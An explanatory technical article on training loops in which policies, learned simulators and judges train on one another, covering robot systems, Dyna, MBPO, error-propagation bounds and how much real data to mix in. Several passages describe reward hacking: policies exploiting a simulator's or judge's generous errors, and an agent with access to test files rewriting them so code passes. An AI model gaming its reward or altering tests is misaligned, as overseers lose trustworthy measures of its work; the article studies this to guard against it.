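# How much fresh real data keeps policies, simulators and judges accurate when they train on one another

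## The training loop and what counts as real data in it

In a closed training loop, machine-learning models produce much of the data on which they, or other models in the same system, later train. The oldest examples come from reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and error from a numerical reward. Dyna, an architecture that Richard Sutton proposed around 1990, let an agent practise on experience from a learned model of its environment. Developers now build such loops for robots, web-browsing agents and language models that write code or solve mathematical problems. They do so because a robot trial occupies a machine and a person to reset it, whereas a model can generate thousands of imagined trials overnight. The danger is that models train on one another's mistakes. Data from outside the loop has to correct these mistakes, and researchers in robotics, statistics and language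 modelling have each tried to work out how much is enough and which part of the loop should get it.

The training loop has up to three learned parts. The policy is the model that acts or answers, and training pushes it towards high scores. The simulator, which many papers call a world model, predicts how the environment will respond to the policy's actions, and often what reward will follow. The judge scores the policy's outputs. It may be a reward model, which is a network trained to predict human verdicts, or a general language model instructed to evaluate them. A rollout is the sequence of states and actions produced by running the policy in the real environment or the simulator.

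### A robot arm that practises in generated video

*VLAW* (Guo, Lee and colleagues, 2026) uses a training loop with a policy, a simulator and a judge for a robot arm that performs five tasks: stacking blocks, opening a book, wiping marks off a whiteboard, scooping snacks into a bowl and drawing a circle. The policy takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs arm movements. The simulator is a video generator that takes the current camera image and a proposed movement and produces the footage that should follow. The judge is a vision-language model that takes 16 frames from a rollout and outputs whether the robot carried out the instruction.

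Before the loop starts, the policy trains on 25 expert demonstrations per task. In each round, the arm first attempts every task 50 times in the real world, and the experimenters mark each attempt as a success or a failure. The simulator trains on all of these recordings, including the failures, together with a large older robot dataset that keeps it from overfitting. The judge trains on the success labels, in the first round only. The policy then runs 500 times per task in the simulator, each time starting from an image taken from a real recording, and the judge filters out the rollouts it scores as failures. Finally, the policy trains on the remaining rollouts and the real successes. After two rounds, the average success rate had risen from 46% to 86.8%. A policy trained only on its real successes, with the same number of real attempts, reached 75.2%.

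The simulator and the judge never train on anything the simulator generated, while the policy trains mostly on its output. *Rollback* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) divides the data the same way in a system that pulls wooden blocks from a tower, tosses balls and plays tabletop curling. Only real recordings update the simulator, and the policy trains on a mixture of demonstrations, real attempts and simulated ones.

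Some designs freeze parts of the loop, and others combine them. In *GroundedDream* (2026), the simulator learns from 80 real-robot trajectories, and then both it and the judge stay frozen while the policy trains. *Co-Evolving Policy and Reward for Code Generation* (2026) examines a loop in which one set of trainable weights serves as both policy and judge, so training the model to judge also changes how it writes code. According to the paper, this can raise the training reward with no gain, and possibly a loss, on unseen problems.

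### What each kind of ground truth can correct

Ground truth means a signal that no model in the loop produced. It comes in several kinds that are poor substitutes for one another.

A real transition records a state, an action and the state that actually followed. Transitions are a natural way to correct a simulator, and nobody has to annotate them because, as Luo and colleagues point out, the recorded next state is itself the right answer. Guo and colleagues tested the effect of such data by replaying real movements in their simulator. After training on expert demonstrations alone, the simulator showed success in 11 of 20 interactions that had failed in reality. After training on the policy's own attempts as well, it did so in 1 of 20, but it also turned 4 of 30 real successes into failures, up from 2. Both versions were trained on real data, but the demonstrations contained very few failures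 to learn from.

Even a perfectly accurate judge of videos would not have caught those 11 errors, because the generated videos did show successes. People labeling the same videos would have missed them too.

Human labels can correct the judge by supplying verdicts on whether an outcome was what people wanted. According to *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026), the judge is weak because a reward model compresses many considerations into a single number, and surface traits that used to accompany approval, such as length, formatting or an authoritative tone, survive that compression better than substance does. Labels from another AI model are cheaper, but the policy then learns that model's approximation of human judgement, including its blind spots. These labels do not count as ground truth, because the model that issues them has become the judge.

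Code and mathematics allow firmer checks. An executed test records what a program does when it runs. The result can overrule a judge's approval of the code, but only for the cases the test covers, and an agent with access to the test files may rewrite them. Checking an answer means comparing the policy's final result with a known one. This doesn't test the derivation, so a lucky guess with an invented derivation gets the same score as a valid proof.

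Human-written text corrects a language model's estimate of what people write and how often, including rare topics and phrases. It doesn't show whether a particular new answer is right, so a loop could add a large amount of it every round and still have a judge that accepts wrong proofs.

### Stale, exploited or degraded

A part of the loop goes stale when the policy changes and that part is not updated. The simulator learned from states that an earlier policy visited, and a better policy visits different ones. *WoVR* (2026), another robot system, therefore collects a limited set of new rollouts from the improved policy and refines the simulator on them. Luo and colleagues compared a frozen simulator with a continually updated one, running 150 trials of each. Their robot extracted a block in 97 trials (64.67%) with the frozen simulator and 104 (69.33%) with the updated one, a difference well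 within chance. It made contact with the right block in 118 trials with the frozen simulator and 134 with the updated one, a difference that is harder to attribute to chance.

Errors in a simulator or judge are exploited only when something is optimised against it. Any simulator or judge is sometimes too harsh and sometimes too generous, and a policy trained for a high score drifts towards the generous errors. Luo and colleagues give the example of a simulated block that stays upright when it should topple. A search over possible actions finds the move, and the loop records a success. The judge in *VLAW* could have been exploited in the same way. Guo and colleagues tested its yes-or-no answers on 40 rollouts that they had labelled by hand. It accepted 8 of the 18 failures, a false-positive rate of 44%, and 15 of the 22 successes, so 8 of the 23 rollouts it accepted were failures. (With only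 18 failures in the sample, the true false-positive rate could be anywhere from about a quarter to two thirds.) They then accepted a rollout only if the model gave "yes" a probability above 0.8, which cut the false positives substantially.

A model can degrade even without optimization pressure or distribution shift. When it trains on its own output, whatever it rarely produces becomes even rarer in the data its successor sees. Researchers call the progressive result model collapse. The review *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) reports that it typically begins after just a few generations when each cycle includes too little fresh real data. In *VLAW*, only the policy runs this risk.

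These problems call for different kinds of real data. A stale simulator needs transitions from the current policy, and more recordings of the old policy will hardly help. An exploited judge needs ground truth on the outputs the policy now favours, which a random sample may miss. A degrading generator needs a steady supply of real data that still includes rare cases. *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (2026) makes a similar distinction for language models that reward themselves: a constant fraction of real data prevents the data from collapsing, but that guarantee does not extend to a judge that drifts while it retrains on the policy's outputs.

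One failure can also lead to another. In *World Models for Embodied Intelligence*, Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) sketch the sequence: synthetic data teach a model its own artefacts, a critic rewards those artefacts, and the policy then learns actions that lead to them. The checks inside the loop now all agree with one another, so they call for a held-out audit, a test against dynamics and failures that no part of the loop can train on.

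### Share, ratio and weight

Papers report the quantity of real data in at least three ways. Two of these are the real share, β, which is the fraction of a training batch that is real, and the real-to-synthetic ratio, μ, which is the number of real samples per synthetic sample. They are related by β = μ/(1 + μ) and μ = β/(1 − β). Each round of *VLAW* uses 50 real and 500 imagined rollouts per task, so μ = 0.1 and β = 9.1%. The two values are close when real data is a small part of the mix, but equal quantities of real and synthetic data give μ = 1 and β = 50%.

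The real weight, w, is the influence that the fitting procedure gives to the real data as a whole, regardless of how many real and synthetic samples there are. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (He, Xu and Cheng, 2025) shows that, when estimating an average, pooling the real and synthetic data is equivalent to setting w = β. A developer who can tell the real data from the synthetic can choose a different w. For a given w, each real sample must count w/(1 − w) ÷ μ times as much as a synthetic one. The values at w = 0.5 are as follows.

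| Real samples per 500 synthetic | Ratio μ | Share β | Influence of one real sample at w = 0.5, in synthetic samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.01 | 1% | 100 |
| 50 | 0.1 | 9.1% | 10 |
| 125 | 0.25 | 20% | 4 |
| 500 | 1 | 50% | 1 |

Real data can make up 1% of a system's training data and still provide half its training signal if the real samples are weighted heavily enough. This weighting also amplifies the quirks of those few samples.

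Filtering changes the share of real data again. At the starting success rate of 46%, about 23 of 50 real attempts in *VLAW* would be kept as training examples. If the judge passed 100 of the 500 imagined rollouts, real data would make up 19% of what remained. If it passed 400, the share would be 5%. It also matters whose behaviour the real data records. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey of simulators for language-model agents, describes a web-browsing system called DynaWeb that mixes imagined rollouts with a small fraction of real expert trajectories. These show real web pages, but the policy didn't produce them, so they probably contain few of its typical mistakes.

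Real data also differs in age. Fresh real data is ground truth collected in the current round, a fixed set is one old collection that the loop reuses, and an accumulated set keeps the old data and adds the new. *VLAW* uses an accumulated set. By its second round, the pool holds 100 real rollouts per task and 500 newly imagined ones, so β is 17% before filtering, but only 50 of the real rollouts are fresh.

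He et al. sort the statistical literature by which data each new model trains on. Under replacement, it trains only on the newest synthetic data. Under accumulation, it trains on the original real set and all synthetic data since. A third scheme combines the original real set with the latest synthetic batch. He et al. study a fourth, which combines the latest synthetic batch with fresh real data. In the first three schemes, all synthetic samples descend from a single batch of real ones and cannot contain more information than that batch did. *Preventing Model Collapse Under Overparametrization* (2025) reaches a matching result for a class of linear models, where without fresh real data the best weight on real data is 1, meaning the synthetic data add nothing.

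Imagined rollouts clearly helped in *VLAW*, probably because its simulator and judge had already been trained on large outside datasets. The statistical models don't account for this source of information.

### A one-variable picture

Suppose a single number could sum up the error of a whole loop. The following recursion is an illustration with invented values, and measures no actual system:

error next round = (1 − a) · g · (error now) + s

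Here g is the factor by which the loop would amplify existing error if nothing corrected it, a is the fraction of error that real data removes per round, and s is the new error each round introduces.

If g = 1.2 and a = 0.05, the old error is multiplied by 1.14 each round and grows without limit. The loop is stable only if (1 − a) · g is below 1, which means a must be above 1 − 1/1.2, or about 0.17. With a = 0.25, the multiplier is 0.9 and the error settles at s/(1 − 0.9) = 10s, ten times the error that one round introduces. Just above the threshold, at a = 0.18, it settles at more than 60s. The pull a differs from the share β, since a 9% share of well-chosen failures may pull harder than a 30% share of old demonstrations.

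*Preventing Model Collapse* (Marchi, Silvestre and colleagues, 2026) analyses a similar recursion, in which a generator learns from a growing pool of human and synthetic samples. In its equation, the ratio μ sets the pull towards the human distribution, and a separate term represents new training error. When that error is zero, the loop settles at a mixture of the human distribution, with share β, and the model's own output as sampled, with share 1 − β. Developers often sample at a low "temperature", which exaggerates whatever is already common. Suppose people choose between two phrasings 70% to 30%, half of all new data is human, and the temperature is 0.5. Solving the equation then gives a resting point of about 83% to 17%, which is stable but doesn't match the human distribution.

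He and colleagues find another lower limit on the error in their setting. With a fixed weight and a fixed number of fresh samples per round, the error never falls to zero, however long the loop runs, because each round discards the real data from earlier rounds.

A runaway loop is hard to tell from a stable one in a short experiment, such as the two rounds Guo and colleagues ran. Starting from zero error, the runaway loop with a = 0.05 has an error of 2.14s after two rounds, and the stable loop with a = 0.25 has an error of 1.9s. After ten rounds, the errors are 19s and 6.5s.

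## How errors in a learned simulator reach the policy

The recursion above describes how a loop's error changes from round to round. Within a round, the error starts when the simulator mispredicts a single step. The error grows because the simulator uses each prediction as input to the next, and it reaches the policy because the policy trains on the resulting rollouts.

### Dyna, step by step

Sutton, in *Integrated Modeling and Control Based on Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Programming*, tested Dyna on a maze of 6 by 9 cells with a reward at the goal. In the variant called Dyna-Q, the agent keeps a table of values, Q(x, a), each of which estimates the future reward from taking action a in cell x. The simulator is a second table, which lists the next cell and the reward for each action. The agent repeats these steps:

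1. Take the action with the highest value in the real maze.
2. Store the resulting reward and next cell in the simulator. (With a table, storing a transition and fitting the simulator are the same thing. With a neural network, fitting is a separate step.)
3. Move Q(x, a) towards the reward plus γ times the best value in the next cell. The discount factor γ, a number just below 1, makes later rewards count for less.
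4. Pick a cell and an action, look up the outcome in the simulator, and make the same update from it. Do this several times, then return to step 1.

Sutton measured the benefit of simulated steps with Dyna-AHC, an agent that stores its policy separately from its values. With 100 simulated steps per real one, the agent generally found the best path by its fourth trip. Without simulated steps, it learned only one more move per trip, working back from the goal. But the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that if a simulator holds one incorrect transition, an agent may reinforce a wrong value many times.

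Sutton made the simulator wrong on purpose in two further experiments. In the first, he blocked the short path after 1,000 steps and opened a longer one. Dyna-Q reliably found the detour after about 800 steps, while Dyna-AHC earned almost no more reward. In the second, a shortcut opened after 3,000 steps and the old path stayed open. Plain Dyna-Q never found the shortcut. Only a version with a bonus for actions it had not tried for a long time found it, and the bonus slightly lowered its reward before the shortcut opened.

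Where to collect real data depends on whether the simulator overestimates or underestimates the value of a route. If it overestimates the value, the policy takes the route in reality and records what happens, which provides data to correct the error. But the policy avoids routes the simulator undervalues, so no fresh data corrects those errors unless some real trials are deliberately assigned to those routes.

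### Model-based policy optimization

In *When to Trust Your Model*, Janner, Fu and colleagues (2019) replaced the tables with neural networks. They tested their method, model-based policy optimization (MBPO), on bodies that hop, walk and run in the physics engine MuJoCo. MuJoCo stands in for the real environment, and the learned networks are the simulator.

MBPO's simulator is an ensemble of seven networks, each trained on a different random resample of the stored real transitions. Each network outputs a mean and a variance for the next state and reward. The variance captures randomness in the environment, while disagreement between the networks indicates a lack of data. At every simulated step, MBPO picks one network at random to make the prediction.

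The policy learns with soft actor-critic, a standard method that uses two kinds of network. A critic estimates the future reward of an action, as Q does in Dyna. An actor learns to prefer actions with high estimates while keeping some randomness in its choices.

MBPO fits the ensemble to all real data so far and then takes 1,000 real steps. After each real step, it picks 400 stored real states at random, runs the current policy in the simulator for k steps from each, and makes 20 to 40 policy updates. With k = 1, this produces 400 simulated transitions for each real one, or μ = 0.0025, but real transitions make up 5% of each policy batch.

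On Ant, a four-legged body, MBPO matched after 300,000 real steps what soft actor-critic alone achieved after 3 million, but it fails on several tasks from another benchmark, DeepMind Control. Janner and colleagues also varied the rollout length, k, on the one-legged Hopper. Raising k gradually from 1 to 15 worked best, and keeping it at 1 gave much of the benefit. Rollouts of 200 steps were fairly accurate but trained a worse policy, and rollouts of 500 steps were too inaccurate for effective learning.

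### How a one-step error grows

Asadi, Misra and Littman (2018), in *Lipschitz Continuity in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, proved a limit on the error after n steps:

error after n steps ≤ Δ · (1 + K + K² + … + Kⁿ⁻¹)

Here Δ is the largest error the simulator makes in one step. K is the most by which one step can multiply the distance between two states, taking either the simulator's value or the environment's, whichever is smaller. A ball rolling to rest in a bowl has K below 1, because small differences die out. A pencil balanced on its tip has K above 1. Suppose a simulator misplaces a robot's gripper by up to 1 mm per step:

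| K | After 1 step | After 5 steps | After 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1 mm | 4.1 mm | 9.9 mm |
| 1 | 1 mm | 5 mm | 50 mm |
| 1.1 | 1 mm | 6.1 mm | 1.16 m |

These are worst cases. The limit is exact for some deterministic, linear systems, and in others the errors may partly cancel.

More real data can lower Δ, but how much this helps depends on K. At K = 1, halving the one-step error doubles the number of steps before the gripper is 50 mm off. At K = 1.1, halving it delays an error of 1.16 m only from step 50 to about step 57.

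How much a simulator's predictions degrade over a long rollout also depends on how it was trained. *Efficient VLA Reinforcement Learning via Subchunk Rollouts in Latent World Models* (2026) replays recorded 100-step action sequences through several simulators of robot manipulation. Starting at step 50, one comparison model's predictions deviated substantially on several recordings, and by step 100 they were severely corrupted for all three long tasks. The predictions of a model trained specifically for long rollouts degraded much less.

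### What the return bounds say about rollout length

Janner and colleagues translated simulator error into lost reward. For a policy trained on full-length rollouts, their guarantee is:

true return ≥ simulated return − 2γr(m + 2p)/(1 − γ)² − 4rp/(1 − γ)

A return is the expected sum of discounted rewards, in the real environment or in the simulator. The largest possible reward in one step is r. The simulator's error, m, is the average gap between its predicted distribution of next states and the true one. The average is over the states that the data-collecting policy visited, at the time step where that average is largest. The policy shift, p, is the largest gap in any state between the current policy's action probabilities and the data-collecting policy's. Both gaps are total variation distances, which run from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that never overlap.

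The effective horizon is 1/(1 − γ), or about 100 steps at γ = 0.99. The penalty for simulator error grows with the square of this horizon, because the error builds up over the steps and the return adds up rewards over those same steps. With rewards between 0 and 1, m = 0.01 and no policy shift, the penalty at this horizon is 198. Returns cannot exceed 100, so there is no guarantee even for a simulator that is 99% right by this measure.

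For rollouts that branch from real states and last k steps, the guarantee, with its terms collected, is:

true return ≥ branched return − 2r · [γᵏp/(1 − γ)² + 2p/(1 − γ) + k(m + 2p)/(1 − γ)]

The branched return is the return from following the data-collecting policy in the real environment up to the branch, then the current policy for k simulated steps. Simulator error is now multiplied by k and by one factor of the horizon instead of two. The first term is the penalty for starting from states that an older policy chose, and it shrinks as k grows.

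Each additional simulated step lowers the bound's first term by γᵏp/(1 − γ) and raises its last term by (m + 2p)/(1 − γ), which is at least twice as much even if the simulator is perfect on familiar states. The bound is therefore lowest when the rollout length is zero. Taken literally, this means discarding the simulator and training on real transitions, even ones collected by an older policy.

This pessimism comes from the 2p next to m. The proof assumes nothing about how well the simulator generalises, so it has to allow for the worst wherever the new policy acts differently from the old one. Janner and colleagues measured what actually happens. They trained simulators on one policy's data, let the policy go on learning, and checked the predictions against each later version. The error rose as the policy moved away, but it rose more slowly when the simulator had trained on more data. If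 m′ is the simulator's error on the states that the current policy visits, the bound becomes:

true return ≥ branched return − 2r · [γᵏp/(1 − γ)² + km′/(1 − γ)]

An extra step now helps as long as m′ is below γᵏp. Roughly, the simulator is worth using when it goes wrong less often than the new policy departs from the old one. With p = 0.1 and γ = 0.99, the best k is 69 if m′ = 0.05, 11 if m′ = 0.09, and zero if m′ is 0.1 or more.

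The measurement justifies using a simulator but does not restore the guarantee. It comes from experiments on particular tasks, which measured error and policy shift differently from the theorem, so the measured slopes cannot be substituted directly into the inequality. It does show that real data lowers a simulator's error on familiar states and slows the growth of error on unfamiliar ones. A loop that collects more real data per round should therefore be able to let its policy change more before the next collection.

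### The contraction account

*A Contraction Approach to Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Fan and Ramadge, 2020) reaches a similar bound without tracking the error step by step. It analyzes how often a policy visits each state in the long run, with later visits discounted. If we move a distribution over states one step forward and mix in a fraction 1 − γ of starting states, the long-run distribution is the only one that stays the same. This operation is a contraction, meaning that it shrinks the distance between any two distributions to at most γ times its previous value.

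It is therefore enough to run the simulator for one step from each state that the real system visits. The resulting mismatch, divided by 1 − γ, limits how far the simulator's long-run distribution can be from the real one. In the example above, the penalty falls from 198 to 99, although the squared horizon remains. The penalty also now uses the average error over all visited states rather than the average error at the worst time step.

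Fan and Ramadge give branched rollouts their own discount factor, b, so they last 1/(1 − b) steps on average. At b = 0.9, or ten steps, the penalty for simulator error drops from 99 to 9, but the difference between the states in short and long rollouts adds another 10.

By Janner and colleagues' bound, very long rollouts are best when the simulator is nearly perfect, because long rollouts replace the old policy's behaviour with the new one's. Fan and Ramadge object that this contradicts the known build-up of error, and their own bound always gets worse with rollout length. The two bounds cover different averages over a branched rollout, so both can be correct, but neither settles the best length in practice. Fan and Ramadge's bound is tightest at a rollout length of b = 0, where an agent rewarded for speed minus effort would stand still because it never looks ahead.

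They also point out a gap between MBPO's theory and its experiments. MuJoCo is deterministic, and the total variation distance between two deterministic predictions is 1 if they differ even slightly. Measuring error as a physical distance solves this, but the operation is a contraction only if the discount factor times the amplification per step is below 1. The amplification now includes the policy's own reaction to a misplaced state. With a discount factor of 0.99 and an amplification of 1.1, long rollouts fail the condition because the product is 1.09. Short rollouts with b = 0.9 just meet it, since 0.9 × 1.1 is 0.99.

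### Real states as starting points

MuJoCo episodes last 1,000 steps. If every rollout started at the beginning of an episode, the simulator would have to predict hundreds of steps in a row to show the policy the later states. MBPO starts rollouts from stored real states, so no simulated state is more than k steps from a real one. *Trust the Model Where It Trusts Itself* (Frauenknecht, Eisele and colleagues, 2024) observes that the stored real data both trains the simulator and determines where rollouts start.

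Real data can also supply the states from which the simulator starts its predictions, and the real share β does not measure this use. A policy batch has β = 0 whether its predictions are all one step away from real states or all 500 steps away, although the one-step batch is much closer to real data.

Li, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *When to Trust Your Data*, tested the effect of distance directly by running MBPO on a balancing task with one-step and ten-step rollouts, keeping the total number of simulated transitions the same. With ten-step rollouts, the policy needed more real interaction to reach the same performance.

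Designers must also choose which real states simulated rollouts start from. MBPO draws evenly from all the states it has stored, so after 100,000 real steps the latest 1,000 supply only 1% of the starting points. Dyna-Q originally started from recent states. Recent states should keep the policy shift p small, while older ones add variety.

*The Effect of Planning Shape on Dyna-style Planning in High-dimensional State Spaces* (2018), a study of Atari games, concludes that one-step rollouts would bring little benefit even with a highly accurate simulator. A single simulated step from a state the agent has already visited may teach it little more than replaying its stored experience would.

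### Why average error understates the harm

The policy inherits the simulator's errors and also exploits them. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) therefore treats simulator error as a decision problem as much as a prediction problem. Earlier work on Dyna-style planning named the effect "hallucinating value".

The simulator for Sutton's maze is a table of about 200 transitions. If one of them wrongly leads through a wall, the table is still 99.5% correct, but every planned route will use that passage if it shortens the way to the goal.

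A policy can exploit a simulator's errors even when the simulator is unbiased. Suppose 100 plans are all worth exactly 10, and the simulator's estimate for each is off by a random amount with mean zero and standard deviation 1. The plan with the highest estimate will appear to be worth about 12.5. With 10,000 such plans, it will appear to be worth nearly 14. The average error is zero in both cases, but searching more plans increases the overestimate for the one chosen.

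Developers also usually measure average error on states that earlier policies visited, rather than those the new policy will visit. When the contraction condition fails, Fan and Ramadge can prove only that low average error on real data ensures that a policy that works in reality also works in the simulator. Developers need the converse, that a policy that works in the simulator also works in reality, but low average error does not ensure it.

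Janner and colleagues suggest that short rollouts limit exploitation by giving the policy few chances to rely on the simulator's mistakes. They ran a trained Hopper policy in both the simulator and the physics engine, and the returns matched closely. Across their tasks, the simulator tended to underestimate the real return.

### Stopping or filtering rollouts

A fixed k doesn't account for the simulator being more reliable in some states than in others. MACURA, a method from Frauenknecht and colleagues, instead stops each rollout where the ensemble's members disagree by more than a threshold, with an upper limit of ten steps. The threshold is the disagreement on the first simulated step from real states, scaled by a factor the developer chooses. MACURA learned faster than MBPO on most MuJoCo tasks. Part of the gain came from better real data, since in the main comparison MACURA explored the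 real environment with random noise and MBPO did not. Without the noise, MACURA did substantially worse on a humanoid body, because the region in which the ensemble agreed did not expand effectively.

The policy exploited the simulator when the threshold for discarding rollouts was high. A very low, more cautious threshold also made training unstable, probably because the remaining rollouts were too alike and the critic overfitted to them.

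Other methods use different warning signs. *Learning to Combat Compounding-Error in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2019) trains an estimator of the error that will accumulate from each state and sets the rollout length accordingly. Li and colleagues discard simulated states that lie too far from any real one. Their filter can remove a state from the middle of a rollout and keep a later one, and it becomes more lenient as the simulator improves. MBPO with this filter needed fewer real steps, even with a single network instead of an ensemble, but on two of the three tasks each method was run only once.

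All of these methods depend on the quality of the warning. When Frauenknecht and colleagues replaced theirs with an earlier method's disagreement measure, learning diverged. *Adaptive Rollout Truncation Based on Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) applies truncation to the rollouts on which the simulator itself trains. It also tries a warning that takes less computation, which switches off parts of a single network at random and compares the outputs. This never triggered a truncation at two of the settings tested, and the paper favours an ensemble.

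*Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (Ni, Derman and colleagues, 2025) challenges the preference for short rollouts. Its agent learns from a fixed dataset and collects no fresh real data. Its rollouts also start from real states and stop where the ensemble disagrees, but they often run for 64 to 512 steps, and versions with short rollouts failed because they relied too heavily on the critic. A rollout of H steps ends with the critic's estimate of all later reward, weighted by γᴴ. At γ = 0.99 that weight is 99% after one step, 53% after 64 and under 1% after 512. Critics tend to overestimate actions missing from the data, and longer rollouts pass on less of that error but more of the simulator's. Short rollouts probably work in MBPO because its policy keeps trying overrated actions in the real environment and recording the results.

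An alternative to stopping a rollout is to subtract a penalty from the reward wherever the ensemble disagrees. Ni and colleagues show the drawback with two slot machines, only one of which is covered by the data. A large enough penalty keeps the agent on the known machine permanently, even if the other pays better, much as the shortcut in Sutton's maze goes unexplored.

Ensemble disagreement also doesn't reveal errors that all the members share. They can make the same mistake because they train on resamples of the same data and usually have the same design. Suppose seven networks predict that a pushed block will slide between 10.0 and 10.2 cm, but it slides 14 cm. The predictions differ by at most 0.2 cm, yet each is wrong by about 4 cm. Frauenknecht and colleagues' method assumes that each network is flexible enough to represent the true dynamics. If a relevant variable, such as the friction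 of the table, is missing from the input, no network can meet that assumption, and adding more networks will not help.

Truncation would not stop such a rollout, and a rule that collects real data only where the ensemble disagrees would never collect the transition that exposes the mistake. Li and colleagues' distance filter would also miss the mistake if the block started near a recorded position. Some real trials therefore have to be run where the ensemble agrees, especially on actions that the policy has come to choose more often.

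## What share of real transitions the policy needs

A loop can use each real transition it collects to train the simulator, to train the policy directly, or both. MBPO does both, and 5% of the transitions in its policy's batches are real. Later work reports this figure as MBPO's fixed setting, but Janner and colleagues did not state or justify it in their paper, and their pseudocode updates the policy on simulated data only.

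With a 5% real share, MBPO's policy trains on as much real data as soft actor-critic (SAC), the method it builds on. SAC makes one update per real step, on a batch of real transitions. MBPO makes at least 20 updates per real step, and 20 batches that are each 5% real contain one full batch of real transitions and 19 from the simulator. Raising β to 50% with the same number of updates would make the policy reuse each real transition ten times as often. Heavy reuse can make a policy worse. In *On Effective Scheduling of Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, Lai, Shen and colleagues (2021) ran SAC with 20 updates per step, all on real data. On some complex tasks, including Ant, it did worse than with one update, probably because it overfitted the few transitions it had.

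### A bound that includes the real share

Lai and colleagues also derived what the best share depends on. Their proof covers a simpler relative of MBPO, fitted value iteration, which repeats four steps:

1. Draw a set of states.
2. For each state and each possible action, take the next state from the real environment with probability β, and from the simulator otherwise.
3. Give each state a target: the highest sum, over all actions, of the reward and γ times the current value of the next state.
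4. Fit a new value function to these targets.

The final policy picks the action with the highest value. With probability at least 1 − δ, the return it loses compared with the best possible policy is limited by four terms:

lost return ≤ representation error + estimation error + model error + stopping error

Representation error and stopping error don't depend on β. Representation error remains when the value function is too simple to match its targets, however much data there is. Stopping error shrinks with each iteration.

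Estimation error comes from fitting the value function to a limited sample. If n real samples make up a share β of the data, the full dataset has n/β samples. The average size of the estimation error falls roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of that total, so adding simulated data reduces it.

Model error is proportional to σ · z, where σ is the scale of the simulator's one-step error. The proof needs z to be large enough that, most likely, no simulated sample has an error above σ · z. The largest of many errors tends to be larger than the largest of a few, so z rises with the number of simulated samples, n(1 − β)/β. The values below assume 10,000 real samples, 100 iterations and δ = 10%.

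| Real share β | Simulated samples | Estimation error, relative to β = 5% | z |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 190,000 | 1 | 6.1 |
| 20% | 40,000 | about 2 | 5.8 |
| 50% | 10,000 | about 3 | 5.6 |

Raising the share of real transitions, β, from 5% to 50% triples the estimation error and lowers z by only 8%. That may still be worthwhile with a poor simulator, because σ multiplies z. The bound omits the constants needed to weigh these two effects, so it can't be used to find the best β.

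In both terms, the share of real transitions, β, matters almost entirely through the total number of samples, n/β, where n is the number of real transitions. The best total therefore stays about the same as real data accumulates, and the best β rises roughly in proportion to n. If that total is 200,000, the best β is 5% with 10,000 real transitions and roughly 50% with 100,000.

The proof assumes that the dynamics are deterministic and that the distance between the predicted and true next state follows a half-normal distribution (the right-hand half of a bell curve) with the same σ everywhere. Lai and colleagues checked this on newly collected transitions, typically 10,000, and found that the errors roughly followed that shape. But they pooled all states, whereas an optimised policy drifts towards states where the errors favour it. The proof also assumes that the reward is known, and it needs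 real outcomes for every action from the same state, which a walking robot cannot provide.

The argument for a rising β also holds σ fixed, but in a loop the accumulating real data trains the simulator too, and a better simulator strengthens the case for simulated data. *Learning to Walk With Less* (2025), which studies a four-legged robot and uses a physics engine in place of the real environment, accordingly lowers the real share by phasing in simulated rollouts during training. Its policy learns from data that the current policy has just produced (on-policy learning), so old real data doesn't accumulate in the policy's training set. This may be why a falling real share suits it.

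### AutoMBPO

To find good schedules in practice, Lai and colleagues trained a second reinforcement-learning agent as a controller that adjusts MBPO's settings during a run. In their system, AutoMBPO, the controller receives the number of real transitions so far, the simulator's error on held-out data, the critic's loss, the size of recent policy changes, the latest return and the current settings. At regular intervals it multiplies β by a constant, divides it by the same constant or leaves it unchanged. It also decides whether to retrain the simulator and can change the number of policy updates and the rollout length by one. Its reward is the average return of the policy that MBPO is training.

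The AutoMBPO experiments covered six tasks, three in MuJoCo and three in PyBullet, another physics engine. On all six, the controller started β at 5% and raised it during training. AutoMBPO had higher returns than the original settings on every task. The paper plots the returns without listing final values, but the p-values for the difference, over ten trials per task, range from 0.00006 to 0.028. A controller that could change only β kept much of the gain on almost all tasks. Starting β at 50% instead of 5% had little effect on final performance.

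The rising schedules are consistent with the bound, but finding them took a great deal of real data. For Hopper, the controller learned from 100 training runs of 50,000 steps each, or 5 million steps in total, to improve runs of 100,000 steps. Reusing a controller can reduce the data needed per task, since one trained on a single PyBullet task also beat the original settings on the other two.

### Tasks on which simulated data did only harm

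*Stealing That Free Lunch* (Barkley and Fridovich-Keil, 2025) compared MBPO with SAC on 6 tasks from OpenAI Gym, the benchmark behind MBPO's reputation, and 15 from DeepMind Control. Both benchmarks run on MuJoCo and use similar bodies, such as hoppers, walkers and humanoids. All rollouts lasted one step, so errors could not build up over a rollout.

On Gym, MBPO learned faster than SAC and reached higher returns. On DeepMind Control, with the same settings, its policy never did better than an untrained one on six tasks (seven in the researchers' later paper). On the other tasks, it did about as well as SAC at best and learned more slowly at worst. Aligned Latent Models, which uses a different simulator and base algorithm, also failed on six DeepMind Control tasks. It learned well on them once Barkley and Fridovich-Keil removed its simulated rollouts.

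They then varied the simulated share of each batch from 0, which amounts to SAC, to MBPO's usual 0.95 on two of the failing tasks, hopper-stand and humanoid-stand. The policy's final return fell as the simulated share rose, and on humanoid-stand even a minimal amount of simulated data did severe damage. Taken at face value, the sweep means that these policies need 100% real data.

Inaccurate predictions by the simulator could explain the failures. Barkley and Fridovich-Keil measured its error in predicting the next observation and reward, as a percentage of the size of the true values. The error settled well below 25% on all six Gym tasks. It settled above 100% on the failing hopper tasks, which is worse than predicting zero for everything, and above 25% on the other failing tasks. They measured this on stored transitions that the simulator had trained on, so its error on a new policy's states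 may have been even larger. They also did 441 tuning runs, varying settings such as the size of the simulator's networks, their learning rate and how often the networks retrained. Some settings reduced the simulator's error, but none produced a policy that learned reliably.

Next, they replaced the learned simulator with a perfect one. They altered DeepMind Control so that the physics engine could start from any stored state, and used it to generate the "simulated" transitions. β was still nominally 5%, but every transition was now correct. The policy now improved on six tasks, including some on which MBPO had failed completely. On four of them, it still didn't consistently learn faster than SAC.

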